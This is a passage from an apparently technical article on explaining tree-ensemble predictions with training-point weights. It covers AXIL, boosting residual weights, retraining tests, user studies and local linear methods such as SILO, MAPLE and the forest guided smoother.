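where Wₜ replaces each point's value by the average over its leaf in tree t, and I is the identity matrix. If y is the list of outcomes, the predictions so far are Kₜ₋₁y and the residuals are (I − Kₜ₋₁)y. The new tree averages the residuals within leaves, which is the job of Wₜ, and the model adds λ times the result. Every step is linear in y as long as the trees' structure is held fixed.

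Geertsema and Lu work through four points with outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4, two trees and λ = 1/2. The first tree groups points 1 and 2, and points 3 and 4. The second groups 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. For point 1 the weights develop like this:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| After tree 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 |
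| After tree 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.75 |

A boosted model's weights always sum to one, but unlike a forest's, they can be negative, because boosting fits residuals, which subtract earlier predictions from the outcomes. Raising a training outcome can therefore lower a boosted prediction.

If every tree uses all the training points once, as in a forest without bootstrap sampling, each column of K also sums to one. In the running example, C's weights in the predictions for the six training points are 1/6, 0, 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which sum to one. Every training point has the same total weight over the training set, so we can't use the totals to tell which points matter most to the model as a whole.

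For a million training points, K would take up 8 terabytes. Geertsema and Lu avoid building it by working backwards from the last tree, which takes about T × N steps per prediction. With 100 trees and ten million points, they computed the weights for ten predictions in 121 seconds.

### Testing AXIL with the trees fixed and with retraining

Geertsema and Lu compared AXIL mainly with two other methods. One is *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020), which measures how similarly the ensemble treats two points, then uses this similarity to fit a surrogate that imitates the ensemble's predictions. The surrogate's prediction is a sum of contributions from training points, and those contributions are the explanation. Because they come from the surrogate, they explain the ensemble only as well as the surrogate imitates it.

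*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduces BoostIn, which goes through the boosted trees in order. Whenever a training point shares a leaf with the query, BoostIn estimates how the point affected the error on the query at that stage, and it adds up these estimates. It therefore measures the point's effect on the error rather than on the prediction, which is what AXIL measures.

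In their first test, Geertsema and Lu trained boosted models of 100 trees on 20 regression datasets with 252 to 10,000 rows. They raised the outcomes of 30 training points, one at a time, by one standard deviation, kept the trees fixed, and correlated each method's scores with the resulting changes in up to 50 test predictions. AXIL's correlation was 1.000 on every dataset, while TREX averaged about 0.67 and BoostIn about 0.28. AXIL's correlation had to be 1.000 because the AXIL weights were used to calculate the true changes. The test shows that TREX and BoostIn measure something different, but it provides no evidence about retraining.

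The second test is harder. For each of up to 100 test predictions per dataset, Geertsema and Lu ranked the training points by the size of their scores, ignoring signs. They removed the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model from scratch and recorded how far the prediction moved. AXIL had the largest average movement on 14 of the 20 datasets and was best or statistically tied for best on 18. It was the sole winner on only five, so on the other 13 at least one rival did about as well. Four datasets show how loosely the two tests are related:

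| Dataset | TREX correlation, trees fixed | BoostIn correlation, trees fixed | AXIL movement | TREX movement | BoostIn movement | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.60 | 0.42 | 13.99 | 9.75 | 7.16 | 1.33 |
| Concrete | 0.81 | 0.04 | 3.84 | 3.39 | 3.27 | 0.85 |
| CPU | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

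On the CPU data, BoostIn's scores are almost unrelated to the fixed-tree changes, but it finds points that matter nearly as much after retraining. Signs are probably part of the reason. A higher prediction can raise or lower the error, depending on whether it is above or below the true outcome, and this can remove a correlation without changing a ranking by absolute size.

The removal test suggests that removing points with large weights and retraining tends to change predictions much more than removing random points. It doesn't check whether the weights predict the size or direction of the change. Both tests used boosted trees, where changing an early tree alters the residuals that every later tree fits. A forest grows its trees independently, so neither test's result necessarily holds for forests.

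### One removal can rearrange the trees

Brophy and colleagues tested the assumption that the trees stay fixed more broadly, on 22 datasets and four boosting packages. As a benchmark, they deleted each training point in turn, retrained and recorded the change. These changes had a very low correlation with the scores of every other method they tried, most of which hold the trees fixed. They also confirmed that deleting a single top-ranked point was enough to change which training points shared leaves with the query.

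Fixed-tree scores predicted the effect of deleting one point poorly, but the result was reversed for groups of points. The benchmark finds the single most influential point by definition, yet deleting its top two points together had less effect on average than deleting only the first. LeafRefit, which removes a point from its leaves without changing the cuts, chose better groups. Brophy and colleagues attribute this to noise. Deleting one point can change which of two nearly tied cuts is chosen, and the resulting jump is little help in predicting what happens when other points are deleted too, so similarity to the query is a steadier guide.

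They also changed the outcomes of high-ranked points instead of deleting the points, which is closer to what the forest weights measure. LeafRefit ranked first. TREX also ranked highly, as did an even simpler method that scores training points by how often they share small leaves with the query. That simpler score is closely related to the forest weights, so this is some of the more encouraging evidence for them, although the models were again boosted.

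### Log-loss boosting and neural networks

If the trees' structure is held fixed, the weighted sum is exact for regression forests, for classification forests that average probabilities, and for boosting with squared error. It is not exact for boosted classifiers trained with log-loss, the usual error measure for probabilities. Such a model starts from the log-odds of the class, which is log(m/(N − m)) when m of the N training points belong to the class. With six points, going from one member to two adds 0.92 to this starting value, and going from two to three adds 0.69. The effect of one point's outcome depends on the others, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. Geertsema and Lu note that later trees could restore linearity only by exactly cancelling this dependence. The sum is also not exact for boosting with absolute error, because the trees fit the signs of the residuals.

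They also prove that no fixed weights exist for what they call ordinary neural networks, in which the outcomes change several layers during training and the layers' effects multiply or pass through nonlinear functions. The proof is less informative than it sounds, because one condition in the definition of an ordinary network already requires the final prediction to be nonlinear in the outcome. Still, layers do combine in these ways, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the nonlinear effects canceled exactly.

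What remains for such models is a first-order approximation. If F(y) is the prediction after training on outcomes y, and J is its slope with respect to each outcome, then for a small change δ

F(y + δ) ≈ F(y) + Jδ

Geertsema and Lu leave open how well this works in practice. Related work on deleting training data suggests that first-order methods can do very well for neural networks. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a way to predict how a network's outputs change when random training examples are deleted, using gradients taken through the training process. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested such predictions against actual retraining at four stages of training, with 48 removals of 1% of the data at each stage. The median correlation was 0.99 at three stages and 0.86 at the stage where the model first became accurate at its task.

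So the evidence from retraining is stronger for neural networks than for tree ensembles, even though only the ensembles have exact weights. Those weights are exact for fixed trees, but that doesn't help once a change in the data makes the cuts jump, whereas a network's parameters can respond smoothly to small changes.

### Retraining forests themselves

Researchers have also deleted training data from actual forests, though mostly to answer other questions. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) describes a forest that can delete training points without being retrained from scratch. Some cuts near the top of each tree are random, so they rarely have to change, and the algorithm rebuilds a lower part only when a deletion makes its cut invalid. The forest doesn't use bootstrap sampling, because a point that appears several times in one tree's sample is harder to remove. *Example-based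 Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this forest to find subsets of the training data that contribute to a model's bias. Neither paper compares the forest weights at a query with the change in that one prediction after retraining. The comparison would be easy to run on any forest small enough to regrow a few hundred times.

An ordinary bootstrap forest already contains a version of the experiment. Averaging only the trees for which a training point is out of bag estimates what the forest would have predicted at the query without that point. But the estimate is noisy. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 omit any given point, and if the trees' predictions at the query have a standard deviation of 10, the average of those 184 has a standard error of about 0.74. Removing one point among thousands will often change the prediction by less than that, so detecting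 the change would take many more trees.

*The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) sets out a related calculation that uses all the trees. For training point i it takes

covariance, across trees, of (times the sample includes i) and (the tree's prediction)

This covariance measures how the forest's prediction responds if the point becomes slightly more common in the samples and the trees' cuts can change as a result. Statisticians use these covariances to estimate how uncertain a forest's prediction is, but one can also compare them with the forest weights. If a point has zero weight but a covariance clearly different from zero, it affects the prediction mainly through the cuts, and the weights alone don't show that effect.

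## What can a person learn from the weights?

In the running example, the whole explanation is that C has half the weight and A, D and E share the rest. Real forests give longer explanations. Rosaler and colleagues, of the asset manager BlackRock, trained a forest on US corporate bond trades to predict how far a trade's price would be from the previous day's closing price, using 18 features of the bond and the market. For 50 random test trades, they ranked the training trades by weight and counted how many they needed to come close to the forest's prediction. On average, they needed about 500 of the 7,500 training trades.

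That is one trade in fifteen, or about 7%, although Rhodes and colleagues later quoted the figure as 15%. The weights rule out most of the data, but 500 trades are still too many to read to understand one price. A list of feature scores for the same prediction would have only 18 entries. A second forest, which predicted only whether the price would rise or fall, needed even more trades. The number varies a lot between predictions. For one trade whose direction the forest got wrong, two training trades had far more weight than any others, so a short explanation would have covered much of the prediction.

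### Past quarters as analogies

The weights are easier to interpret when the reader already knows the training points. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) used them in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* to explain economic forecasts, where each training point is a month or quarter of US history. In their presentation of the work at the European Central Bank (2026), the quarterly data had 1,732 features, mostly lags and moving averages, but only 252 quarters, so a list of weights is much shorter than a list of feature scores. Because the quarters are in chronological order, one can also plot the weights on a timeline to see which periods stand out.

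One of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' forests used data up to May 2024 to estimate the probability of a US recession a year later, and put it at roughly 70%. The largest contributions came from the recession of the early 1980s and the financial crisis of 2008. An economist can dispute those comparisons, for instance by pointing out that banks were in better shape in 2024 than in 2008. But a familiar analogy can still be a bad one. In 2022, another of their forests predicted that the economy would shrink in early 2023, also with heavy weight on the financial crisis and on earlier periods of fast interest rate rises. They concede that this forecast was far off.

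They summarise a list of weights by its concentration:

concentration = sum of the largest 5% of weights / sum of all weights

(For models with negative weights, they ignore the signs.) If every quarter counted equally, the concentration would be 5%. For their forest's inflation forecasts, it was 51% for the third quarter of 2020, 15% for the first quarter of 2021 and 33% for the second quarter of 2022. In 2020 the machine-learning models gave heavy weight to the financial crisis, and all the forecasts were too low. In early 2021 the forest had no close match in the past, so it spread its weight widely and predicted roughly the historical average of 3.6%. Inflation was 4%. The most concentrated of the three forecasts therefore relied on a poor analogy. High concentration means that a prediction depends on few points, which is a reason to look at them, but it doesn't show whether they are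 a good basis for the prediction.

A large weight also doesn't mean that a point moved the prediction much. The six outcomes in the running example average 22.33, and the forest predicts 22 at the query. If we measure each point's contribution from that average, as

wᵢ × (yᵢ − average outcome)

then C contributes −1.17, A −2.06, D −0.06 and E +2.94. These add up to −0.33, the gap between the prediction and the average. C has the most weight, but E and A pull hardest, in opposite directions. If we had measured from zero instead, C would have contributed 10 of the 22 and looked the most important by far. The same thing happens in the economic forecasts. For the end of 2009 the models put high weights on earlier recoveries, but growth in those quarters had been close to average, so they hardly moved the forecast. And when the outcome is 1 for a recession and 0 otherwise, a quarter without a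 recession contributes nothing if one measures from zero, however large its weight.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that this way of reading a model "leads nowhere" in large cross-sectional datasets, which are tables of many separate cases, such as loan applicants or patients. The cases have no natural order to plot them in, and there are too many weights to look at one by one. Forests are popular for this kind of table. Even for economic data, the weights come without any measure of uncertainty, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list confidence bands as future work.

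### Using the weights to judge a prediction

Nobody has to read a long list to make use of it. A program can use the weights to check how well the forest does on similar cases. Rosaler and colleagues calculate

weighted error at x = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × | yᵢ − prediction at training point i |

In the running example, the forest's average error on its own training points is 2.4. The weighted error at the query is 2.6, close to that average. For an input with x1 above 7 and x2 at most 5, the weighted error rises to 4.3, because half the weight is on training point E, which the forest misses by 6.67.

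The bond forest's average training error was 18.27. One trade had a weighted error of 36.67, about twice that average. It lay in a region with few training trades, and the forest's prediction for it was far off. Another trade had a weighted error of only 7.23, and the prediction was close. Rosaler and colleagues picked these two trades as illustrations, but they also found better evidence: the average error rose steadily with the weighted error over the whole test set.

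The weights also show how much the outcomes behind a prediction vary. At the query in the running example, the forest averages outcomes between 10 and 40, with a weighted standard deviation of 8.9. If x2 rises past 5, the prediction barely changes, from 22 to 21.33, but the outcomes lie between 12 and 30 and the standard deviation falls to 5.2. This spread is useful even to someone who never looks at individual training points.

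The weighted error uses the forest's errors on its own training points, which are too small because each point helped to predict itself. In their 2025 work on localised uncertainty, Rhodes and colleagues use out-of-bag errors instead. To make a 90% prediction interval, they collect the out-of-bag errors of all the training points that have any weight at the query, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors, and add each to the prediction. The interval is wider where the forest predicts similar points less accurately.

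On 35 regression datasets, they compared these intervals with two alternatives. One uses the errors of all training points, which makes every interval equally wide. The other, called a quantile regression forest, takes percentiles of the weighted outcomes instead of the errors. The new intervals had an average score of 1.97, against 1.85 and 1.76. The score was

1 / [ width × (1 + | coverage − target | ) ]

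where coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside their interval. This score is too kind to narrow intervals. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that should cover 95% of outcomes but covers only 85% is about 27% narrower than it should be. The penalty for missing the target is only 10%, so the faulty interval gets the better score. Rhodes and colleagues do report that about 200 neighbours were generally enough to reach the right coverage, which is more reassuring than the score.

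For classification, they define a trust score as the weighted share of training points that the forest classified correctly out of bag. They tested it on 72 datasets by discarding the least trusted predictions first and measuring the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy averaged 0.932 across all discard rates. A much simpler score, the difference between the forest's two highest class probabilities, reached 0.929. Their best-performing score compared a point's closest neighbours in one class with its closest neighbours in the others and reached 0.965, but an older proximity measure reached 0.964. The weights therefore add little here to what a forest already provides. Rosaler and colleagues' classification example has a similar problem. They report a weighted probability of 0.62 for a wrong prediction and 0.98 for a correct one, but the weighted probability is the forest's own estimate.

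### Do similar cases help people decide?

Several recent experiments compared two kinds of explanation, similar cases and feature scores, but none showed people a forest's own weights. In the closest, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group got no advice, and another got the prediction of a 100-tree random forest, along with its confidence and accuracy. The other four groups got all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction. After a practice round, each person decided on eight applications, and the forest was right about five of them.

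The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people followed the forest or on how hard they found the task. SHAP increased the estimated odds of a correct decision by about 40% (0.34 in log-odds). The p-value was 0.035, above the 0.01 threshold Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. With about 48 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from either the similar applications or SHAP.

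Cau and Spano's study also didn't test the forest weights. They chose the three applications by ordinary distance between rescaled features, so these may not be the ones with the most weight. And they showed the forest's predictions for those applications instead of the true outcomes that the forest averages.

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) also included both kinds of explanation in a medical experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They randomly assigned 121 clinicians to three versions of a system that diagnosed strep throat from phone photos. One version showed the system's general accuracy, another showed how much each of four visible signs contributed to the diagnosis, and the third showed four example cases. The clinicians diagnosed more accurately with the system than with the Centor score, a standard score based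 on symptoms and age, but they trusted the system's advice less and asked for more tests to confirm it. Each clinician used the system for only four patients, and it was a mock-up whose advice was always right, so the study couldn't test whether examples help people notice when a model is wrong.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that examples and rules were persuasive and often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even incorrect ones. It adds that results are often inconsistent across user studies.

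Better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Their decisions improved when they were shown two similar texts or when words picked out by LIME were highlighted, but they also improved when random words were highlighted.

Explaining a prediction by showing similar cases may expose other people's records, a problem that feature scores mostly avoid. A bank that explained a loan decision this way would have to reveal something about other applicants, or disguise their records enough to make the comparison less useful.

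### Similar in what respect?

The biggest gap in the weights is that they name similar cases without giving the features that made them similar. At the query in the running example, where x1 is 5 and x2 is 4, points A, D and E each have a weight of 1/6, but for different reasons:

- A shares a leaf with the query in tree 2, because both have x1 below 7 and x2 below 5.
- D shares one in tree 1, because both have x1 between 3 and 7. Tree 1 never looks at x2.
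- E shares one in tree 3, because both have x1 above 3 and x2 below 5.

Nobody could work this out from the three equal weights, and looking at the points themselves may even mislead a reader. If the table had a third feature that no tree used, and C matched the query on it exactly, the reader might well conclude that this feature mattered.

People who use the weights therefore get the reasons from elsewhere. Rosaler and colleagues use SHAP to find the two or three most important features for a prediction, then plot the training trades on those features, highlighting the heavily weighted ones. They present the weights as a complement to SHAP, not a replacement. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues rely on economic history, suggesting that 2024 resembled the early 1980s because interest rates had risen fast to fight inflation. That is plausible, but it's their interpretation, and the forest might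 have matched the two periods on any of its hundreds of other features.

One could also use features to choose which cases to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with a neural network that read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The 98 participants, recruited as native English speakers, judged whether the network had read each digit correctly, with three examples to help them. Half the test digits were ones the network had misread. One group saw the nearest neighbours according to the network, while the other saw examples typical of the predicted digit in the image regions that LIME and a related method had marked as important.

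People who saw the typical examples judged correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the nearest neighbours, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7, but they didn't trust the system more or find the examples more helpful.

The typical examples were further from the digit being classified than its nearest neighbours were. The formula that ranks them uses only the class that the network predicted, not the digit itself. As written, it would select the same three examples for every image that the network classified as a 4. These examples help people see what a 4 should look like and notice when an image doesn't match, but they don't explain why the network classified this particular image as a 4.

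The trees contain the reasons that the weights leave out, because a training point and a query that share a leaf satisfy the same list of split conditions. But in a forest of 500 trees, one heavily weighted training point may share hundreds of leaves with the query, each with its own list.

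## Can the weights be turned into feature effects that still describe the forest?

One slope per feature would be much shorter than hundreds of lists of conditions. Each slope would give the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. But a forest's slopes are zero almost everywhere. In the running example, the prediction is 22 throughout the query's cell, where x1 lies between 3 and 7 and x2 is at most 5. The prediction changes only at the cuts, where it jumps and has no slope.

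### Measuring the jumps

One way around this is to take a larger step. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends forward differences for tree-based models:

effect of a step h = prediction at (x1 + h, x2) − prediction at (x1, x2)

This is the exact change in the prediction for any model. From the query (5, 4), a step of 1 in x1 changes nothing, a step of 3 adds 11.33, and a step of −3 subtracts 9.67. The paper suggests choosing a step that suits the question, such as one kilogram of body weight, and warns against steps that leave the region of the data, because a forest predicts unreliably outside it. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) chooses a step for each feature based on the spread of its values, so that the step is likely to cross a cut.

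Another way is to read slopes from the cuts themselves. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, estimates the slope along the feature that a cut uses as

2 × (average right of the cut − average left of the cut) / width of the cell

The factor of 2 is there because the centres of two equal halves are half a cell apart. Following the query down the tree, one updates a feature's slope at each cut on that feature. A feature that the path never cuts gets zero. If the running example's outermost cell spans the data, from 1 to 9 in x1 and from 2 to 9 in x2, the estimates at the query are:

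| | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Tree 2 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| Tree 3 | 4.25 | −1.14 |
| Average | 4.11 | −0.19 |

Wycoff proves that under certain conditions, as the sample grows, these estimates approach the slopes of the smooth function that generated the data. The tree's own slope, however, stays at zero no matter how much data it has.

### Fitting a plane with the forest weights

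Local linear regression is an older way to estimate slopes. It fits a line, or a plane if there are several features, and gives nearby training points more weight. With many features it works badly if "nearby" means ordinary distance, because irrelevant features count as much as relevant ones. Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression*, replaced distance with the forest weights and named the method SILO. At each query x, it finds the constant a and the slopes b that minimise

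Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × ( yᵢ − a − b · (xᵢ − x) )²

and predicts a.

At the query in the running example, the fitted slopes are 4.33 for x1 and −1.84 for x2. The weighted average position of A, C, D and E, the four points with any weight, is (4.5, 3.33), a little below the query on both features, so the regression corrects the forest's average for the difference:

22 + 0.5 × 4.33 − 0.67 × 1.84 ≈ 22.9

SILO therefore predicts 22.9 where the forest predicts 22. The two also respond differently when the input changes. The weights are constant within the cell, so SILO uses the same plane throughout it, and its prediction rises by 4.33 per unit of x1. At the cuts, the weights change and SILO switches to another plane. With x2 at 4, its prediction falls by 2.1 as x1 passes 3 and by 0.2 as x1 passes 7. The forest's prediction rises only at those two cuts, by 9.67 and 11.33.

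The two are much closer over a long distance. Between x1 = 2 and x1 = 8, the forest's prediction rises by 21 and SILO's by 22.9. So SILO's slopes roughly describe the forest's trend across the whole example, but they are wrong for almost any small step.

### Local linear forests

In the running example's outer cells only three training points have weight, so a plane passes through all three exactly, noise included. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Local Linear Forests*, reduce this kind of overfitting with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared slopes to the quantity being minimised. At the query, the penalty has this effect:

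| λ | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SILO) | 4.33 | −1.84 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 3.43 | −1.14 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 1.25 | −0.17 | 22.5 |

As λ grows further, the slopes approach zero and the prediction returns to the forest's 22. Friedberg and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. This is sensible for prediction, but a small slope may then reflect a strong penalty rather than a weak effect.

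They also change how the trees grow. Before each cut, the algorithm fits a ridge regression to the points in the cell, and then it looks for the best cut of the residuals. The trees no longer need to approximate a straight line with a staircase, because the final regression will supply the line. Friedberg and colleagues show the difference on a standard test function:

y = 10 sin(π x1 x2) + 20 (x3 − 0.5)² + 10 x4 + 5 x5 + noise

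An ordinary forest cuts very often on x4, which has the strongest linear effect. A local linear forest cuts mostly on the other three features and rarely on x4 or x5. Its weights are harder to read as an explanation because two points can differ a lot on x4 and still share leaves, even though x4 strongly affects the prediction.

The predictions improve. Friedberg and colleagues note that Bloniarz and colleagues had reported only about a 5% reduction in squared error on this function. With 10,000 training points and 20 features, Friedberg and colleagues' method had a typical error of 1.46, against 1.83 for an ordinary honest forest. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 70% of the time, against 52% for the forest, so both sets were far too narrow. These results all concern the prediction. Friedberg and colleagues write that estimating the slopes could also be of significant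 interest, but that they have "not yet explored this topic".

### MAPLE

Plumb and colleagues wanted an explanation with few features, so they added a selection step to SILO and called the result MAPLE. It works as follows:

1. Grow a forest and look at the first cut of each tree. A feature's score is the total reduction in spread that first cuts on it achieve. This scoring method is called DStump.
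2. Keep the d features with the highest scores, where d is the number that gives the best predictions on validation data.
3. At each query, fit the weighted regression using only those features, and predict with it.

In the running example, every tree first cuts on x1, so x2 scores zero. If d is 1, MAPLE gives x1 a slope of 3.93, leaves out x2 and predicts 24.0. If d is 2, MAPLE is identical to SILO. MAPLE selects the same features for every query, so it can miss a feature that matters only in one region and first appears deeper in the trees. Plumb and colleagues suggest, as future work, selecting features along the query's own paths. A reviewer of their paper also pointed out that MAPLE has to solve a new regression for every query.

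They compared its predictions with those of other models on eight public datasets. The typical errors on five of them are below, with every outcome rescaled to a standard deviation of one:

| Dataset | Linear regression | Random forest | SILO | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| Communities | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.688 |
| Crimes | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.531 | 0.331 |
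| Happiness | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Music | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.881 | 0.764 |

MAPLE did at least as well as the forest on every dataset except Music. But its largest gains came on Crimes, Happiness and Day, where a single linear regression for the whole dataset was about as good and would have been much easier to explain. Housing and Communities are better evidence for MAPLE, since it beat both the forest and the linear model there.

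A slope near zero in MAPLE can mean that the feature has no effect, or that its effect is a jump somewhere else. Plumb and colleagues use the weights to distinguish the two. They simulated 200 points with five features, only one of which affected the outcome, and fitted a forest. They then found the 20 training points with the most weight at various inputs. When the effect was a straight line, those points lay roughly evenly on both sides of the input, except near the edge of the data. When the effect was a step, nearly all of them lay on the input's side of the jump, and they changed abruptly once the input crossed it. If the heavily weighted points lie mostly on one side of the input along some feature, that feature's effect probably includes a jump that the slope doesn't show.

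### The forest guided smoother

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Forest Guided Smoothing*, leave the forest as it is and replace its weights with a smooth bell curve of about the same reach. They call this the forest guided smoother. It has four steps:

1. Divide the data into two halves and grow an ordinary forest on the first half.
2. Summarise how far the weights reach around the query x in a bandwidth matrix, Hₓ = [ Σ wᵢ(x) (xᵢ − x)(xᵢ − x)ᵀ ]^½.
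3. Give each point in the second half a weight from a bell curve centred at x, with its width set by h × Hₓ.
4. Fit a linear regression with these new weights.

With a single feature, Hₓ is simply the typical distance between the query and the training points that have weight. With several features, it also records whether those points lie along a diagonal. (The formula in the paper divides the sum by the number of points as well. That would make the curve far narrower than the weights it is meant to match, since they already sum to one.)

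The running example has too few points to divide, so we use all six for both purposes. The typical distance from the query is 2.2 along x1 and 1.8 along x2. With h at its default of 1, C gets 60% of the new weight, D 19%, A 12% and E 7%. B and F, which had no weight in the forest, share the remaining 2%. The slopes are 4.19 and −1.68 and the prediction is 22.8, all close to SILO's.

A user can vary the scale h to look at the same query at several resolutions. A small h uses only the closest points, so the slopes are noisy. As h grows, the weight spreads more evenly and the slopes approach those of one linear regression for the whole dataset.

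Dividing the data solves the problem that made the textbook variance formula fail for forests. The forest learns its cuts from the first half, so the weights in the final regression don't depend on the outcomes in the second half. Each slope is then a fixed weighted sum of those outcomes, Σ ℓᵢ yᵢ, and its standard error is

√( Σ ℓᵢ² × σ²(xᵢ) )

where σ²(xᵢ) is the variance of the noise at point i. Verdinelli and Wasserman estimate this variance with a second forest, trained on the squared errors of the first. Because the estimates were sometimes too low, they multiply the standard deviations by 1.5. The standard error treats the first half of the data as given, so it doesn't include how much the slopes would vary if the forest had been different.

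### Intervals and bandwidths in simulations

Any smoother that averages over a neighbourhood has some bias if the true function curves. For this smoother the bias grows roughly with h², so one can estimate it by fitting the smoother at several values of h. If the smoother predicts 22 at h = 1 and 25 at h = 2, a bias of h² would explain both numbers, and the corrected prediction is 21.

Verdinelli and Wasserman tested 90% confidence intervals with this correction on two simulated functions, each with 500 points and five features, at ten random inputs per function. On the function that Friedberg and colleagues used, the intervals contained the true value between 84% and 92% of the time, with an average of 87%. On a function made of two smooth steps, they contained it between 84% and 94% of the time, with an average of 90%.

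These are good results, but Verdinelli and Wasserman say they chose the range of h to get good coverage. It ran from 1 to 5 for one function and from 1 to 30 for the other. Someone with real data couldn't choose it that way. The intervals are also for the true average outcome, not the forest's prediction. For the slopes, they offer only "variability intervals", which describe how much an estimate varies but aren't guaranteed to contain the true slope.

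The two-step function depends only on x1 and x2, so it also tests whether the bandwidths separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. They did, with smaller bandwidths for x1 and x2 than for the other three features. The slopes also separated the two groups at h = 1 and h = 2, but were too noisy to use at h = 0.1 and h = 0.5.

The bandwidths come more directly from the forest than any other part of the method, because Hₓ depends only on the forest's weights and the inputs. A small bandwidth means the forest distinguished sharply between values of that feature near the query. It doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases.

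### County slopes for Covid-19 deaths

Verdinelli and Wasserman also applied the smoother to US county data. The outcome was average daily Covid-19 deaths in early December 2020, and the seven features covered the previous two months. They took logarithms of all the variables and rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of one. Three of the seven slopes are below, with standard errors in brackets:

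| County | People staying home | Previous deaths | People with Covid-like symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, NY | 0.148 (0.056) | 0.128 (0.082) | −0.026 (0.057) |
| Elkhart, IN | 0.204 (0.159) | 0.141 (0.087) | 0.015 (0.119) |
| DuPage, IL | −0.006 (0.089) | 0.211 (0.069) | 0.62 (0.077) |
| Lubbock, TX | 0.105 (0.108) | 0.107 (0.074) | 0.043 (0.094) |

The first slope for New York means that if the share of people staying home were one standard deviation higher, the local model would predict about 16% more deaths. Verdinelli and Wasserman stress that the analysis is predictive, not causal. People probably stayed home more where the epidemic was worse.

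Only three of the 28 slopes for the four counties are more than two standard errors from zero, and one of those, DuPage's slope of 0.62 for symptoms, may be a misprint. It is several times larger than nearly all the others and is the only one printed with two decimals. If the correct value is 0.062, it is smaller than its standard error. Elkhart and Lubbock have no slope that clearly differs from zero, so a health official there would learn little from the table about which features matter locally.

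### Does the smoother match the forest?

Verdinelli and Wasserman checked how much accuracy the smoother loses by estimating the difference between its squared error and the forest's on the two-step function. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.134 ± 4.9, and they concluded that the smoother approximates the forest well.

The interval is too wide to support a strong conclusion. Either method's expected squared error could be higher than the other's by about a fifth of the simulation's noise variance of 25. The estimate's minus sign doesn't show which method did better, because the paper defines the difference as the smoother's error minus the forest's, but its formula for the estimate subtracts in the opposite order.

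Even a narrow interval around zero would not have shown that the two functions agree. If the true average outcome at some input is 22, a model that predicts 20 and a model that predicts 24 have the same expected squared error. Averaging the squared difference between the two models' predictions would measure agreement, and it requires no outcomes. Verdinelli and Wasserman plot the predictions against each other and describe the two fits as very similar. The plot is more relevant evidence, but they don't quantify the similarity, and they add that complex problems with many features might turn out differently.

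Two models can make similar predictions and still have very different slopes. In the running example, the smoother predicts 22.8 and the forest 22, but the smoother's slope for x1 is 4.19 and the forest's is zero.

### Slopes of the outcomes or slopes of the forest?

SILO, local linear forests and the forest guided smoother all fit their slopes to the training outcomes and use the forest only to weight each point. These slopes estimate how the average real-world outcome changes with the features, and they can change even when the forest doesn't.

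If the outcomes of A to F in the running example had been 20, 2, 10, 32, 50 and 20, and the trees had the same cuts, every leaf would have the same average as before. A and B would still average 11, for instance, and C and E would still average 30. The forest would therefore make the same prediction at every possible input. But SILO's slopes at the query would be 5.24 and −1.01 instead of 4.33 and −1.84. An explanation of how the forest responds to its inputs shouldn't change when none of its predictions do, so SILO's slopes must be describing something else.

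The forest guided smoother goes further in this direction because it fits its slopes to the second half of the data, whose outcomes were not used to train the forest.

To describe the forest, one can fit the same weighted regression to the forest's predictions at the training points, which are 12.33, 13, 22, 21.33, 33.33 and 32 in the running example. The slopes become 2.92 and −1.28 for both sets of outcomes. This regression is a surrogate, like LIME's, but it uses real training points and the forest's weights instead of artificial points. Like any surrogate, it can be wrong. If x1 rises from 5 to 6, it predicts 25.7, while the forest still predicts 22.

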